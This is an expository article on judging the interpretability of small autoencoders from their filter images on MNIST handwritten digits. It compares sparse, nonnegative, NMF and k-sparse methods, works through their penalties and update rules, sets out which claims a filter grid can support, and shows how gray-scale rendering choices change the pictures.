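# Judging the interpretability of small autoencoders by looking at their filters on handwritten digits

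## What the filter images are and what they are used to prove

An autoencoder is a neural network that learns to reproduce its input. It passes each input through a layer of hidden units, then rebuilds the input from those units' outputs, called activations. If the inputs are images and the network has a single hidden layer, each hidden unit has one incoming and one outgoing weight per pixel. Researchers can display either set of weights as an image the same size as the inputs, called a filter. On handwritten digits, some filters look like pen strokes, some like blurred whole digits, and some like static.

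Since at least 2010, researchers have printed grids of these filters side by side and concluded, largely by eye, that one training method gives a more interpretable network than another. The network judged more interpretable is usually sparse (few units are active for any one image, or each unit is rarely active), nonnegative (few or none of its weights are below zero), or both.

### The digits and the network

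The digits come from MNIST, a collection of scanned handwriting. LeCun, Cortes and Burges, in *The MNIST Database*, supply 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. They scaled each digit to fit a box of 20×20 pixels, then shifted it so that its center of mass sits in the middle of a 28×28 field. Reading the pixels row by row gives a vector $x$ of 784 numbers, which most experimenters rescale to run from 0 (background) to 1 (ink). The scaling and centering matter for filters because they put every digit in the same place at about the same size. A given pixel then covers roughly the same part of the digit from one image to the next, so the weight on that pixel can be interpreted visually.

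Hosseini-Asl, Zurada and Nasraoui (2015), in *Deep Learning of Part-based Representation of Data Using Sparse Autoencoders*, write the standard one-hidden-layer autoencoder as

$$h = \sigma(W_1 x + b_1), \qquad \hat{x} = \sigma(W_2 h + b_2).$$

The left equation is the encoder and the right one is the decoder. The vector $h$ holds the activations, $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction, and $b_1$ and $b_2$ are biases, constants that shift each sum up or down. The function $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts the weights and biases to lower the average of $\tfrac{1}{2}\|\hat{x}-x\|^2$ over the training images, plus any penalties the method adds on weights or activations.

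The MNIST network has 196 hidden units, so $W_1$ has 196 rows and $W_2$ has 196 columns, each containing 784 numbers. Row $j$ of $W_1$ contains the weights from all input pixels to unit $j$. Reshaping this row into a 28 × 28 image gives the unit's encoding filter, or receptive field. Column $j$ of $W_2$ contains the weights from unit $j$ to all output pixels, and reshaping it the same way gives the unit's decoding filter, or atom.

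The two take part in different sums. To compute an activation, the encoder multiplies the encoding filter by the digit pixel by pixel, adds up the products and the bias, and squashes the total. To compute a reconstruction, the decoder scales each atom $w_j$ by its unit's activation and adds the results to a fixed offset image:

$$\hat{x} = \sigma\Big(b_2 + \sum_j h_j w_j\Big).$$

*Part-based approximations for morphological operators using asymmetric auto-encoders* (Ponchon, Velasco-Forero and colleagues, 2019) describes the decoder as a combination of atoms, up to an offset and an output function. The equations don't require row $j$ of $W_1$ to resemble column $j$ of $W_2$. Showing all of this network's filters would take 392 images, plus one for the offset, and would still leave out $b_1$. Published grids often show only the encoder's filters. *Deep Learning of Nonnegativity-Constrained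 Autoencoders for Enhanced Understanding of Data* (Ayinde and Zurada, 2018), for example, shows $W_1$ for each of the four models it compares on MNIST.

Two common design choices change what a picture stands for. Lemme, Reinhart and Steil (2010), in *Efficient online learning of a non-negative sparse autoencoder*, made both of them in their model, the NNSAE, which computes

$$\hat{x} = W^{\top} f(Wx),$$

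where $f$ is a sigmoid with an adjustable slope and bias for each unit. The same matrix appears twice, an arrangement known as tied weights. Each unit then has one set of 784 numbers that serves as both encoding filter and atom, and one picture shows everything except the unit's slope and bias.

The NNSAE also has a linear output with no squashing or offset, so the reconstruction is exactly the sum of the scaled atoms. Pixel values can therefore fall outside the range from 0 to 1, and Ponchon and colleagues had to clip such outputs before comparing models. A sigmoid output makes the sum harder to interpret, because a sum of zero gives a pixel value of 0.5, which is mid-gray. If all atoms and activations are nonnegative, only a strongly negative offset can produce the blank background around a digit (an offset of −4 gives about 0.02). So even with nonnegative weights, a sigmoid autoencoder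 subtracts a fixed image, the offset, which the usual filter grids omit.

### Matrix factorization has basis images but no encoding filters

Much of this literature measures autoencoders against an older method, nonnegative matrix factorization (NMF). Put the $m$ training images side by side as the columns of a matrix $X$, with 784 rows. NMF looks for two smaller matrices, neither with any negative entry, such that

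$$X \approx WH.$$

The columns of $W$ are $r$ basis images, and each column of $H$ lists how much of each basis image goes into one digit. For a single digit, $x \approx \sum_j h_j w_j$, which is the same sum as in a linear decoder. No number in this sum is negative, so one basis image cannot cancel any part of another. A part-based representation is a code that builds an image in this way, only by adding pieces such as strokes.

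NMF has nothing that corresponds to $W_1$. To encode a new digit, one keeps $W$ fixed and searches for the nonnegative $h$ that fits best. Lemme and colleagues point out that this requires a full optimization for every new batch of data. Ponchon and colleagues mention a shortcut, multiplying the digit by the pseudo-inverse of $W$, but the resulting code can contain negative values. The rows of that pseudo-inverse would be the closest thing NMF has to encoding filters. They contain negative weights when basis images overlap, and would look quite different from the columns of $W$.

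This makes a familiar kind of figure misleading. Hosseini-Asl and colleagues print four panels of 196 "receptive fields" learned from MNIST, one each from an ordinary sparse autoencoder (SAE), the NNSAE, their own nonnegativity-constrained autoencoder (NCAE), and NMF. The SAE and NCAE panels show encoding filters, the NNSAE panel shows filters that both encode and decode, and the NMF panel shows basis images, which should be grouped with atoms. The same paper has a separate figure of SAE and NCAE decoding filters, which are comparable to the NMF basis images, but that figure omits NMF. *Learning a Deep Part-based Representation by Preserving Data Distribution* (2020) mixes objects in the same way. It shows the basis images of an NMF variant as "receptive fields" beside autoencoder weights, and the basis images look much less sparse.

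The choice of which matrix to display may well affect the verdict. Hosseini-Asl and colleagues found strokes and dots in the NCAE's filters and thought the NMF images harder to make out as parts of digits. When Ponchon and colleagues compared atoms with atoms, they judged a sparse version of NMF clean and highly interpretable, the NNSAE's atoms too local, and the NCAE's too global. The two studies also used different variants of NMF, and the atoms that Ponchon and colleagues print come from Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures in the MNIST format. Still, a reader should find out which matrix each panel shows before judging the shapes.

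### Where the habit of looking came from

The practice comes from research on vision. In 1996 Olshausen and Field, in *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code*, trained a model on 16×16 pixel patches from photographs of natural scenes. The model describes each patch as a sum of basis functions, each multiplied by a coefficient, and training balances accuracy against a penalty for spreading activity over many coefficients. Most of the 192 resulting basis functions were localized, oriented and tuned to a particular scale, much like the receptive fields of simple cells in the primary visual cortex. The argument relied heavily on pictures of the basis functions, which was reasonable because physiologists had already measured what simple cells respond to. Filters learned from handwritten digits can't be checked this way, because nobody has an independent measurement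 of a digit's true parts.

Olshausen and Field also ran two checks that later digit studies mostly skip. They first tested the method on artificial images composed of known components, and it recovered the components. Then they measured receptive fields separately from the basis functions. The basis functions in their model compete in the optimization that sets each coefficient, so a unit's response isn't simply its basis function laid over the image, and the pattern it responds to could have differed from the pattern it adds to an image. They presented spots at every position, recorded the responses, and found receptive fields very similar in form to the basis functions but somewhat more selective.

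Daniel Lee and Sebastian Seung introduced the vocabulary of parts three years later, when they applied NMF to photographs of faces. Their basis images resembled noses, mouths and other features, whereas principal component analysis, which permits subtraction, gave distorted whole faces. The NCAE and its successor by Ayinde and Zurada, the L1/L2-NCSAE, were inspired by this result and by sparse coding. Both are autoencoders that discourage negative weights, which NMF forbids.

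"Sparse autoencoder" now means something else in most writing. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, define it as an encoder and decoder that reconstruct the activations at one location inside a large network, such as the output of a layer in a language model, usually with many more hidden units than the activation vector has entries. They trace the method back to Olshausen and Field. An atom is then a direction in the large network's activation space. It has no spatial layout and can't be drawn as a picture, so researchers have to work out its meaning indirectly. Atoms learned from digit images can be drawn, because they have the same layout as the images. Costa, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, went back to MNIST because researchers had rarely tried the modern designs in small, controlled settings. They trained five designs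 on it and drew the atoms that were active most often. In four designs, these atoms looked something like pen strokes. In the fifth, which uses the simplest activation function (ReLU, which sets negative values to zero), they looked closer to whole digits. That difference is easy to see in the drawings and would be far harder to notice inside a language model.

### One picture, three claims

People use grids of filters to support at least three claims, each of which requires more evidence than the one before.

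The most modest claim is about a filter's shape: most of the weights are near zero, the large ones lie close together, few are negative, and the outline looks like a stroke. The picture is direct evidence for this claim because it shows the weights themselves. The claim is also easy to support with numbers, and Hosseini-Asl and colleagues give histograms of the weights and a sparseness score for each filter alongside their grids. None of this requires running any digits through the trained network.

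A claim about response goes further. It holds that a unit is strongly active when a certain pattern is present in the image and much less active otherwise. There is a real argument from filter to response, and UFLDL's *Visualizing a Trained Autoencoder*, a page from a Stanford tutorial on feature learning, presents it. The sigmoid only ever rises, so a unit is most active when the weighted sum $\sum_i w_i x_i$ is largest. Among all inputs whose length $\|x\|$ is at most 1, the largest sum occurs at

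$$x_i = \frac{w_i}{\sqrt{\sum_k w_k^2}},$$

which is the encoding filter itself, rescaled. That is a precise result about one ideal input. The ideal input may have negative pixels, which no MNIST digit has, and the result doesn't tell anyone how the unit orders real digits or whether it ever becomes active on them. Suppose a unit's filter is a clean vertical stroke, the best-matching digit in the dataset brings the weighted sum to 6, and the unit's bias is −11. Its activation on that digit is $\sigma(-5)$, or about 0.007, and on every other digit it is lower still. The filter would look exactly as good with a bias of −3, which would put the activation at about 0.95. To support a claim about response, one has to record activations over many images.

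The strongest claim is that the unit represents a part of the digits, such as a stroke, and is responsible for reconstructing it. This means that the unit is active when the part is present, its atom adds the part to the reconstruction, and the part is missing when the unit is removed. Supporting the claim takes evidence that the part recurs as a separable piece across digits, as well as evidence about the unit's activations, its decoding filter, and the effect of an intervention such as ablation, which means setting the unit's activation to zero and measuring what changes. A unit can respond reliably to a vertical stroke and still not meet these conditions, because its atom might be faint or show something other than the stroke, or because three other units might have nearly the same atom, so that removing one of the four changes the reconstruction very little.

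A unit also doesn't need a tidy encoding filter to have a role. Ponchon and colleagues propose a model whose encoder is several layers deep, so its units have no encoding filters to draw, but its atoms can be tested as readily as any other model's.

In practice, papers mix claims about the shape of filters with claims about their role, often within a paragraph. Erhan (2009) remarks that first-layer filters trained on digits often take the shape of "stroke detectors", where "stroke" describes the weights and "detector" describes a behavior. Hosseini-Asl and colleagues conclude from sparse, localized filters that the NCAE has discovered the basic structures of handwritten digits. Ayinde and Zurada likewise observe that their encoding filters are sparser and more localized than those of three rival models, and then say that the strokes and dots which make up digits have been "unearthed". The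 grid of filter images in each paper supports the claim that the filters are sparse and localized. For the further claim that strokes are the building blocks of digits, both papers rely on the same grid, together with measures such as reconstruction error that describe the whole network rather than any particular unit.

Ayinde and Zurada also report the activations of individual units, for fifteen pictures of toys from three classes and, in a separate experiment, for a single digit. In the digit experiment, they trained a small network with ten units in its first hidden layer on only the digits 1, 2 and 6. They reported that the fourth and seventh units were the most active for an image of a 2, with activations of 0.12 and 0.13. They add that these units pick out distinct parts of the digit. Activations are the right kind of evidence for a claim about how units respond, but one image only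 shows which units are most active for that image. It would take more images to find out whether the fourth unit is less active for a 1 or a 6, and an ablation to find out whether the network needs that unit to reconstruct a 2.

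## How each training method shapes its filters

Training lowers the reconstruction error in every model discussed so far, but the models add different penalties or constraints. Some penalize activations or weights, some forbid negative numbers, and some limit how many units take part in each reconstruction. These additions probably account for most of the visible difference between the models' filters, and much of that difference can be predicted from the formulas.

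### Sparse activations and sparse weights

These papers use "sparse" to describe both weights and activations. A filter's weights are sparse if most of its 784 values are near zero. A filter image shows only the weights.

A unit can have a sparse filter without being sparsely active, and vice versa. An encoding filter whose only nonzero weight is on the center pixel is as sparse as a filter can be, but its unit responds to every digit with ink there, and many digits do have ink there. A filter that looks like a whole blurred digit, with weights on hundreds of pixels, can belong to a unit that is almost always inactive because its bias is low.

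### Activity penalty and weight decay in the SAE

Hosseini-Asl and colleagues train their SAE by minimizing

$$J = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{r=1}^{m} \tfrac{1}{2}\|\hat{x}^{(r)}-x^{(r)}\|^2 \;+\; \beta \sum_j \mathrm{KL}(\rho\,\|\,\hat\rho_j) \;+\; \frac{\lambda}{2}\sum w^2,$$

with $\beta = 3$, $\rho = 0.05$ and $\lambda = 0.003$. The last sum runs over all encoding and decoding weights and is called weight decay. In the middle term, $\hat\rho_j$ is unit $j$'s average activation over the training images, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the gap between two probability distributions:

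$$\mathrm{KL}(\rho\,\|\,\hat\rho_j) = \rho\log\frac{\rho}{\hat\rho_j} + (1-\rho)\log\frac{1-\rho}{1-\hat\rho_j}.$$

It equals zero when the unit's average activation hits the target $\rho$ and grows as the average moves away in either direction.

The penalty depends only on each unit's average activation. A unit that outputs 1 for one digit in twenty and 0 for the rest gets the same penalty as a unit that outputs 0.05 for every digit, because both average 0.05. Makhzani and Frey (2014), in *k-Sparse Autoencoders*, object to this type of penalty because it doesn't guarantee a sparse code for any particular image. If all 196 units meet the 0.05 target, their activations add up to 9.8 per digit on average, but the total for a single digit could be several times that.

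The penalty affects the filters through its gradient. Ng (2011), in *Sparse autoencoder*, shows that training adds one term to the error signal of each hidden unit:

$$\beta\left(-\frac{\rho}{\hat\rho_j} + \frac{1-\rho}{1-\hat\rho_j}\right).$$

With the settings above, this comes to about +2.8 for a unit whose average activation is 0.2, and about −12 for a unit whose average is 0.01. A positive value lowers the unit's bias and encoding weights. It lowers a weight most if its pixel often has ink on images where the unit's output isn't close to 0 or 1. So the SAE can make an overactive unit less active through a lower bias, negative weights, or both. In the published grids, where gray stands for zero and black for a negative weight, dark pixels often affect which digits activate a unit. For example, a filter shaped like a 3 with a dark patch along its left side gives a lower activation for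 an 8 than for a 3, because the 8 has ink on the patch.

Weight decay explains the blur, because it penalizes the sum of squared weights. Suppose two neighboring pixels nearly always have the same value, and a unit's weights on them must add up to 0.4. Putting all the weight on one pixel gives a sum of squares of 0.16, while splitting it evenly gives 0.08. Decay therefore favors filters that spread their weight over pixels that tend to have ink at the same time, and on centered digits those are neighbors along a stroke or even across a whole shape. Decay rarely produces exact zeros, because its gradient, $\lambda w$, shrinks with the weight. At a minimum of the cost, $\lambda w$ must balance the gradient of the other terms, so a weight is zero only where that gradient is zero too. This is true of encoding weights on pixels that are blank in every image, because an input of 0 contributes nothing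 to the gradient. Decay shrinks those weights to a flat gray border.

An SAE filter should then be smooth, dense and signed. Hosseini-Asl and colleagues describe theirs as blurred digits or parts of digits, and Li, Zurada and Wu (2018), in *Sparse Representation Learning of Data by Autoencoders with L1/2 Regularization*, give nearly the same description. Two course exercises instead describe the expected features as resembling pen strokes. In *Exercise:Vectorization*, from Stanford's UFLDL tutorial, students train an SAE on MNIST with 196 units, $\rho = 0.1$, $\lambda = 0.003$ and $\beta = 3$ for 400 iterations. Li and colleagues list the same settings for their SAE. The other exercise, UNC Charlotte's *HW Assignment 7, Implementation*, is later and uses the same type of cost function.

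Some of the disagreement may come from the data, since UFLDL uses only the first 10,000 images, and some may just be word choice. Students compare their grid with the expected one to check whether their code works, and "pen strokes" is a reasonable description for that purpose (UFLDL also prints two bad grids that point to a bug or poor settings). The same filters are called "blurred digits" when they serve as the baseline for a new method. Either way, a verbal description of an SAE grid is a weak basis for ranking it against another grid.

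### Penalizing only the negative weights

The NCAE keeps the reconstruction error and the KL term and replaces weight decay with a penalty that applies only below zero:

$$\frac{\alpha}{2}\sum f(w), \qquad f(w) = \begin{cases} w^2 & w<0\\ 0 & w\ge 0.\end{cases}$$

The gradient of the NCAE's weight penalty is $\alpha w$ for a negative weight and zero for any other. Hosseini-Asl and colleagues set $\alpha = 0.003$, which is also the value of $\lambda$ in their SAE, so both models penalize a negative weight of a given size equally, but only the SAE penalizes positive weights.

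The NCAE penalizes negative weights no more strongly than the SAE does, but it leaves positive weights unpenalized, which is enough to change the filters. To make a unit less active for an 8 than for a 3, either model can put negative weights on the left side, or raise the positive weights elsewhere and lower the bias. Both options increase the SAE's weight decay penalty. The second adds nothing to the NCAE's penalty, since neither model penalizes biases. NCAE training should therefore shift toward positive weights and low biases.

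The bias then has to take over the job of keeping units quiet. If all of a unit's encoding weights are nonnegative, then its weighted sum is at least zero on any digit, and its activation is at least $\sigma(b)$. An average activation of 0.05 therefore requires

$$b \le \ln\frac{0.05}{0.95} \approx -2.94.$$

Ayinde and Zurada note that a network with nonnegative weights can separate any set of points, given suitable negative biases. A nonnegative network's filters look simpler than an SAE's partly because all the inhibition has moved into the biases, which the filter grid doesn't show.

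Nonnegative encoding weights also make units less selective, because extra ink can never lower a unit's activation. A unit whose filter is a vertical stroke responds at least as strongly to a solid block of ink covering the stroke as to the stroke alone. Having some negative weights can let a unit respond to ink in one place only if another place is blank, which a single nonnegative unit can't do. These limits hold exactly for a strictly nonnegative encoder, but only approximately for the NCAE because its penalty is soft.

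The NCAE's soft penalty also leaves some weights slightly negative. At a minimum of the cost, the penalty's pull on a negative weight, $\alpha |w|$, equals the pull $g$ of the other terms in the negative direction. So $|w| = g/\alpha$, which is small if $g$ is small but isn't zero. Ayinde and Zurada saw many negative weights in the NCAE's weight histograms. They explain that the quadratic penalty acts more strongly on large negative weights than on small ones, which leaves many just below zero. Their L1/L2-NCSAE adds an L1 term, a penalty on absolute size, which they say evens out this difference and makes most of the negative weights nonnegative.

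A true L1 penalty would do that. Its gradient has the constant size $\alpha_1$ however small the weight is, so it can hold a weight at exactly zero whenever the other terms pull with less force than $\alpha_1$. But the L1 penalty has a kink at zero, which can make optimization unstable, so Ayinde and Zurada use a smoothed version. For a negative weight, their penalty is

$$\alpha_1\Gamma(w,\kappa) + \frac{\alpha_2}{2}w^2, \qquad \Gamma(w,\kappa) = \begin{cases} |w| & |w|>\kappa\\[2pt] \dfrac{w^2}{2\kappa}+\dfrac{\kappa}{2} & |w|\le\kappa,\end{cases}$$

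with $\alpha_1 = 0.0003$, $\alpha_2 = 0.003$ and $\kappa = 0.1$. Below $\kappa$ the smoothed function is itself a quadratic, and the gradient of the L1 part is

$$\alpha_1\frac{w}{\kappa} = \frac{0.0003}{0.1}\,w = 0.003\,w.$$

This equals the gradient of the quadratic part, $\alpha_2 w = 0.003w$, so the new term's only effect on every negative weight smaller than 0.1 in size is to double the old pull. The table gives the size of each pull in units of 0.00001.

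| Weight | Quadratic term | Smoothed L1 term | L1 term without smoothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.01 | 3 | 3 | 30 |
| −0.05 | 15 | 15 | 30 |
| −0.1 | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| −0.5 | 150 | 30 | 30 |

At −0.01, an L1 term without smoothing would make the total pull eleven times as strong as the quadratic term alone. With smoothing it is twice as strong. The pull still fades to nothing as the weight approaches zero, which is the very behavior that the L1 term was there to correct. A small negative weight that settles at $g/0.003$ under the NCAE would settle at $g/0.006$ here, at half the size and still negative. (The printed penalty does contain a tiny jump of 0.000015 at zero, from the constant $\kappa/2$, but a constant has no gradient.)

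With these settings, and for weights in this range, the L1/L2-NCSAE is an NCAE with $\alpha = 0.006$. Ayinde and Zurada found fewer and smaller negative weights than in the NCAE. A doubled penalty may well produce that, since the whole network readjusts during training and some weights could cross zero, but the explanation they give doesn't fit their numbers. A run of the plain NCAE at $\alpha = 0.006$ would be the natural control. A much smaller $\kappa$, such as 0.001, would test the L1 idea, because all weights between −0.001 and −0.1 would then get the full constant pull.

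Even with these numbers, comparing the two papers requires care, because Ayinde and Zurada print the reconstruction error without the factor of ½ that Hosseini-Asl and colleagues use. If both formulas match the code, Ayinde and Zurada's reconstruction gradient is twice as large, and their doubled pull on small weights is no stronger relative to that gradient than the pull in the original NCAE.

### Hard limits in the NNSAE and NMF

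The NNSAE removes negative weights through its update rule. Lemme and colleagues show the network one digit at a time and first compute a provisional weight,

$$\tilde w_{ij} = w_{ij} + \eta\,(x_i-\hat x_i)\,h_j,$$

where $i$ is the pixel, $j$ the unit and $\eta$ the step size. They then add a decay of $-\alpha\tilde w_{ij}$ if the provisional weight is negative and $-\beta\tilde w_{ij}$ if it isn't. In their experiments $\beta$ is zero, so positive weights don't decay. With $\alpha = 1$, the decay cancels a negative weight completely and leaves exactly zero.

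This $\alpha$ isn't on the same scale as the NCAE's. The NCAE's $\alpha$ is a coefficient in the loss function, so a negative weight can persist if it reduces the reconstruction error enough. The NNSAE's $\alpha$ is the fraction of a negative weight removed after every training image, whatever the step size. At $\alpha = 0.1$, a negative weight with no other updates would shrink to 1% of its size within 44 images. Lemme and colleagues show the network 10,000 images in each of 100 passes, so it makes sense that they found almost no difference between $\alpha = 0.1$ and $\alpha = 1$.

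The product $(x_i-\hat x_i)h_j$ in the update is the gradient for the tied weights in their decoding role. A full gradient would have a further term for their encoding role, which Lemme and colleagues leave out. Training therefore shapes each filter as an atom, and the encoder uses the same weights.

Atoms under a nonnegativity rule tend to be small because the network cannot subtract surplus ink. Suppose one atom is a complete 3, and the network uses it to help draw a 2. The lower right of the reconstruction now has ink that the 2 lacks. Another unit in an SAE could erase it with a negative patch, but no term in the NNSAE's sum is negative, so the error persists until training lowers the unit's activation or removes the surplus ink from the atom. The ink that remains in an atom is mostly ink that appears on nearly all the digits for which the unit is active. Lemme and colleagues start every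 weight between 0.95 and 1.05, so each filter begins as an almost uniform bright square and gets its shape by losing ink.

A separate mechanism, called intrinsic plasticity, makes the activations sparse. It adjusts the slope and bias of each unit's sigmoid to bring the average activation toward 0.2, and a small constant decay lowers the bias further. Lemme and colleagues measured the sparsity of both filters and activations with the Hoyer score, which is 0 for a vector whose entries all have the same size and 1 for a vector with a single nonzero entry. Turning the weight decay on, from $\alpha=0$ to $\alpha=1$, raised the average score of the filters from 0.53 to 0.93, while the score of the activations fell from 0.40 to 0.35. The network whose filters looked sparser therefore had the less sparse code.

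NMF has no penalty, no biases and no target for activity, only its ban on negative entries. The usual algorithm, which Hosseini-Asl and colleagues also used, comes from Lee and Seung, in *Algorithms for Non-negative Matrix Factorization*. It alternates between two updates:

$$W_{ik} \leftarrow W_{ik}\,\frac{(XH^\top)_{ik}}{(WHH^\top)_{ik}}, \qquad H_{kj} \leftarrow H_{kj}\,\frac{(W^\top X)_{kj}}{(W^\top WH)_{kj}}.$$

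These are gradient steps in disguise. The gradient of $\tfrac12\|X-WH\|^2$ with respect to $W$ is $WHH^\top - XH^\top$. An ordinary step subtracts this, multiplied by some step size, and can land below zero. Lee and Seung give each entry its own step size, $W_{ik}/(WHH^\top)_{ik}$. The subtraction then cancels the old value of $W_{ik}$ and leaves the product above. Multiplying a positive number by a nonnegative ratio can't make it negative, so the algorithm needs no clipping. (*Lee and Seung (2000)'s Algorithms for Non-negative Matrix Factorization* (2025) is a guide to the derivation for readers who want more detail.)

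The ratio's numerator adds up the ink at pixel $i$ over all digits, weighted by how much each digit uses basis image $k$, and its denominator does the same for the reconstructions. If the reconstructions put twice as much ink there as the digits do, the update halves the weight. If the pixel is blank in every digit, the numerator is zero and the update sets the weight to zero, so the border of an NMF basis image goes blank after one update.

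Zeros inside the frame have a more general cause. In *The Why and How of Nonnegative Matrix Factorization*, Gillis (2014) notes that in any solution, each entry of $W$ and $H$ must either be zero or have a zero gradient. An entry stops at zero wherever its best value would be negative, so NMF can be expected to produce sparse basis images without a sparsity penalty. Gillis also argues that the basis images should be localized, because a few of them have to reconstruct many pictures and so should hold features that recur in several of those pictures. This is only a tendency. Hosseini-Asl and colleagues judged most of the basis images that NMF learned from face photographs to be holistic, and digits on a blank background are an easier case.

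A zero in an NMF basis image can come from the training algorithm rather than the data. Multiplicative updates can't change an entry that is already zero, even if raising it would reduce the error. Lee and Seung proved that their updates never increase the error and took this to guarantee a locally optimal solution, but Gillis notes that the algorithm can get stuck at such a zero. *Multiplicative Updates for NMF with β-Divergences under Disjoint Equality Constraints* (2020) calls this "zero-locking" and recommends the standard precaution of starting from positive entries and keeping them above the computer's smallest meaningful number. Someone inspecting NMF images from unfamiliar code should check for that precaution before drawing strong conclusions from a blank region.

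### Limiting the number of active units

The k-sparse autoencoder uses tied weights and linear units, with no penalty on the weights and no constraint on their sign. For each image, it computes $z = W^\top x + b$, where $W$ has one column per unit. It keeps the $k$ largest entries of $z$, sets the others to zero, and reconstructs the image as $Wz + b'$, where $b'$ is the output offset. Training then adjusts only the weights of the $k$ selected units. Every image gets a code with at most $k$ nonzero entries, which the KL penalty can't guarantee.

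Makhzani and Frey trained this model on MNIST with 1,000 hidden units at several values of $k$. Because only $k$ varied, the experiment remains one of the clearest demonstrations of how activation sparsity changes filters. At large values such as $k = 100$, the filters were very local. Around $k = 40$, they covered longer strokes. At $k = 10$, they were so global that Makhzani and Frey judged they no longer divided a digit into parts.

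Here, sparser activations gave less sparse filters. At $k=10$, ten atoms have to supply a whole digit, so each must carry about a tenth of it. With a hundred atoms available, each can be a small fragment. At $k=1$, every digit would be a scaled copy of one atom plus the offset, so the atoms would have to be something like whole digits. Stroke-like filters appear between these extremes, at a value of $k$ that the experimenter picks. Their presence shows that this value suits strokes of that length, but doesn't show that digits are made of such strokes.

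Makhzani and Frey also tested how useful the features were. They froze each trained network, fed its activations to a logistic regression classifier, and measured the error on digit recognition.

| Features given to the classifier | Error |
|---|---|
| Raw pixels | 7.20% |
| k-sparse, $k=40$ | 1.54% |
| k-sparse, $k=25$ | 1.35% |
| k-sparse, $k=10$ | 2.10% |

Makhzani and Frey don't report an error rate for $k=100$, although they say that such local features are too primitive for a simple classifier. The lowest error came at $k=25$, between the settings that gave visible strokes and overly global filters. Even at $k=10$, where the filters weren't parts at all, the error was less than a third of the error on raw pixels, so a classifier can do well with features that don't look like parts. The classifier's input also differed from the code used in training, because they kept more units active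 at test time. This improved the results slightly, and the best result used three times $k$, or 75 active units per digit.

When $k$ is small, some units can go unused. Early in training, a few units are the most active for whole groups of digits, much like cluster centers. The rest rarely or never reach the top $k$, so their weights stop changing. Makhzani and Frey call these units dead, and they avoid the problem by starting at $k=100$ and lowering it gradually over the first half of training. Unused units look different depending on the method. In a k-sparse network without weight decay, a unit that never reaches the top $k$ keeps its random starting weights and looks like static. Hosseini-Asl and colleagues' NNSAE grid contains solid black tiles, which are units whose weights are all zero. The SAE should have few unused units, because the KL term strongly penalizes any unit whose average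 activation falls far below the target.

Other methods produce local filters without restricting signs. PyDeep's *Autoencoder on MNIST*, an example from a software library, reports much more localized and less noisy filters after adding a contractive penalty, which reduces how much the activations change when the input changes slightly. Li and colleagues kept ordinary weight decay at 0.003 and replaced the SAE's KL term with $0.01\sum_j \hat\rho_j^{1/2}$, another penalty on average activation. Many filters shrank to dots or broke into small pieces, and 84 of the 196 encoding filters had a higher Hoyer sparsity score than any encoding filter in their SAE.

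That experiment changed the strength and direction of the penalty as well as its shape. For a unit with an average activation of 0.2, the KL term in their SAE pushes down more than 150 times as hard as the new term does. The KL term also pushes units up when they fall below the target of 0.1, whereas the new term always pushes down. Any of these differences might explain the sparser filters. Still, the result shows that changing an activity penalty can alter the weights considerably, even when the weight penalty stays the same.

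### What fewer dark pixels confirm

Hosseini-Asl and colleagues point out that the NCAE's filters have fewer dark pixels than the SAE's and attribute this to the nonnegativity constraint. Ayinde and Zurada say the same of their added penalty. These claims are reasonable as descriptions of training. The cost function penalizes negative weights, the trained network has fewer of them, and the filter images confirm that the penalty had its intended effect.

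Ayinde and Zurada also describe the result as a more understandable structure because the weights are nonnegative, but the picture gives no independent support for this. If the training images were random noise, NMF would still return basis images with no negative entries and, by Gillis's argument, many zeros, and nobody would learn anything about handwriting from them. A method that forbids or penalizes negative weights should produce a clean grid without dark pixels whether or not its units correspond to anything a person could name.

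One argument for nonnegative weights doesn't depend on how the filters look. If nothing cancels, a person can look at an atom and know that all of its ink ends up in the sum, without checking what other units subtract. This makes the atom easier to read, but it doesn't show that the atom is a meaningful part of a digit.

Connected strokes in a filter come from the data, not from the penalty used in training. None of the formulas in this section refers to a pixel's position, so if someone shuffled the 784 pixels in the same way for every digit and trained again from equally shuffled starting weights, each method would learn the same filters, shuffled. Large weights form lines because neighboring pixels in handwriting tend to have ink together. This is as true for the SAE, the k-sparse autoencoder and the contractive autoencoder as for the nonnegative models, so connected strokes in a grid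 of filters are not evidence that removing the negative weights revealed them.

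## Drawing the filters and choosing which to show

Two people can draw the filters of the same trained network and get grids that look quite different. One might stretch the contrast of each filter separately, or show only the units that are active most often. Either choice can change what a reader concludes about the network.

A sound way to draw the filters is to reshape each row of $W_1$, or each column of $W_2$, into a 28×28 image, using the same pixel order used to flatten the digits into vectors. All the images share one gray scale, with a weight of zero at mid-gray. The figure shows every unit, or a random sample whose size the caption states, with a histogram of the weights beside the grid. Training the network again from several random seeds then tests whether the grid looks broadly the same each time.

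### One gray scale for every filter

A gray scale turns each weight $w$ into a brightness $g$ between 0 (black) and 1 (white). If $s$ is the largest absolute weight the scale has to cover, then

$$g = \tfrac12\left(1 + \frac{w}{s}\right)$$

puts zero at 0.5, places $w$ and $-w$ equally far from mid-gray, and treats all filters alike. Common plotting code often does something else. The function in Deep Learning Tutorials' *Miscellaneous*, a page of a course on neural networks, by default subtracts each filter's own minimum and divides by that filter's own range:

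$$g = \frac{w - w_{\min}}{w_{\max} - w_{\min}}.$$

Suppose a filter contains the weights −0.2, 0 and 0.8. Per-filter scaling turns them into 0, 0.2 and 1, while a fixed scale from −1 to 1 turns them into 0.4, 0.5 and 0.9. With per-filter scaling, the zero weights are nearly black, so a reader who takes dark pixels for negative weights will see inhibition over most of the tile. The −0.2 weight is completely black, just as a weight of −5 would be if it were the lowest in another filter.

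Two other rules fall between these. *display_network.m*, a MATLAB function on GitHub for drawing filters, subtracts the mean of all the weights in the matrix, then by default divides each filter by its own largest absolute value. scikit-learn's *Visualization of MLP weights on MNIST*, an example that draws the first layer of a digit classifier, uses one scale for all filters but cuts it off at half the smallest weight and half the largest. The table applies all four rules to the same three weights, assuming the network's weights average 0.1 and range from −0.6 to 1.

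| Rule | −0.2 | 0 | 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each filter from its minimum to its maximum | 0 | 0.2 | 1 |
| Subtract the overall mean, divide by the filter's largest absolute value | 0.29 | 0.43 | 1 |
| Shared scale, cut off at half the extremes | 0.13 | 0.38 | 1 |
| Fixed scale from −1 to 1 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

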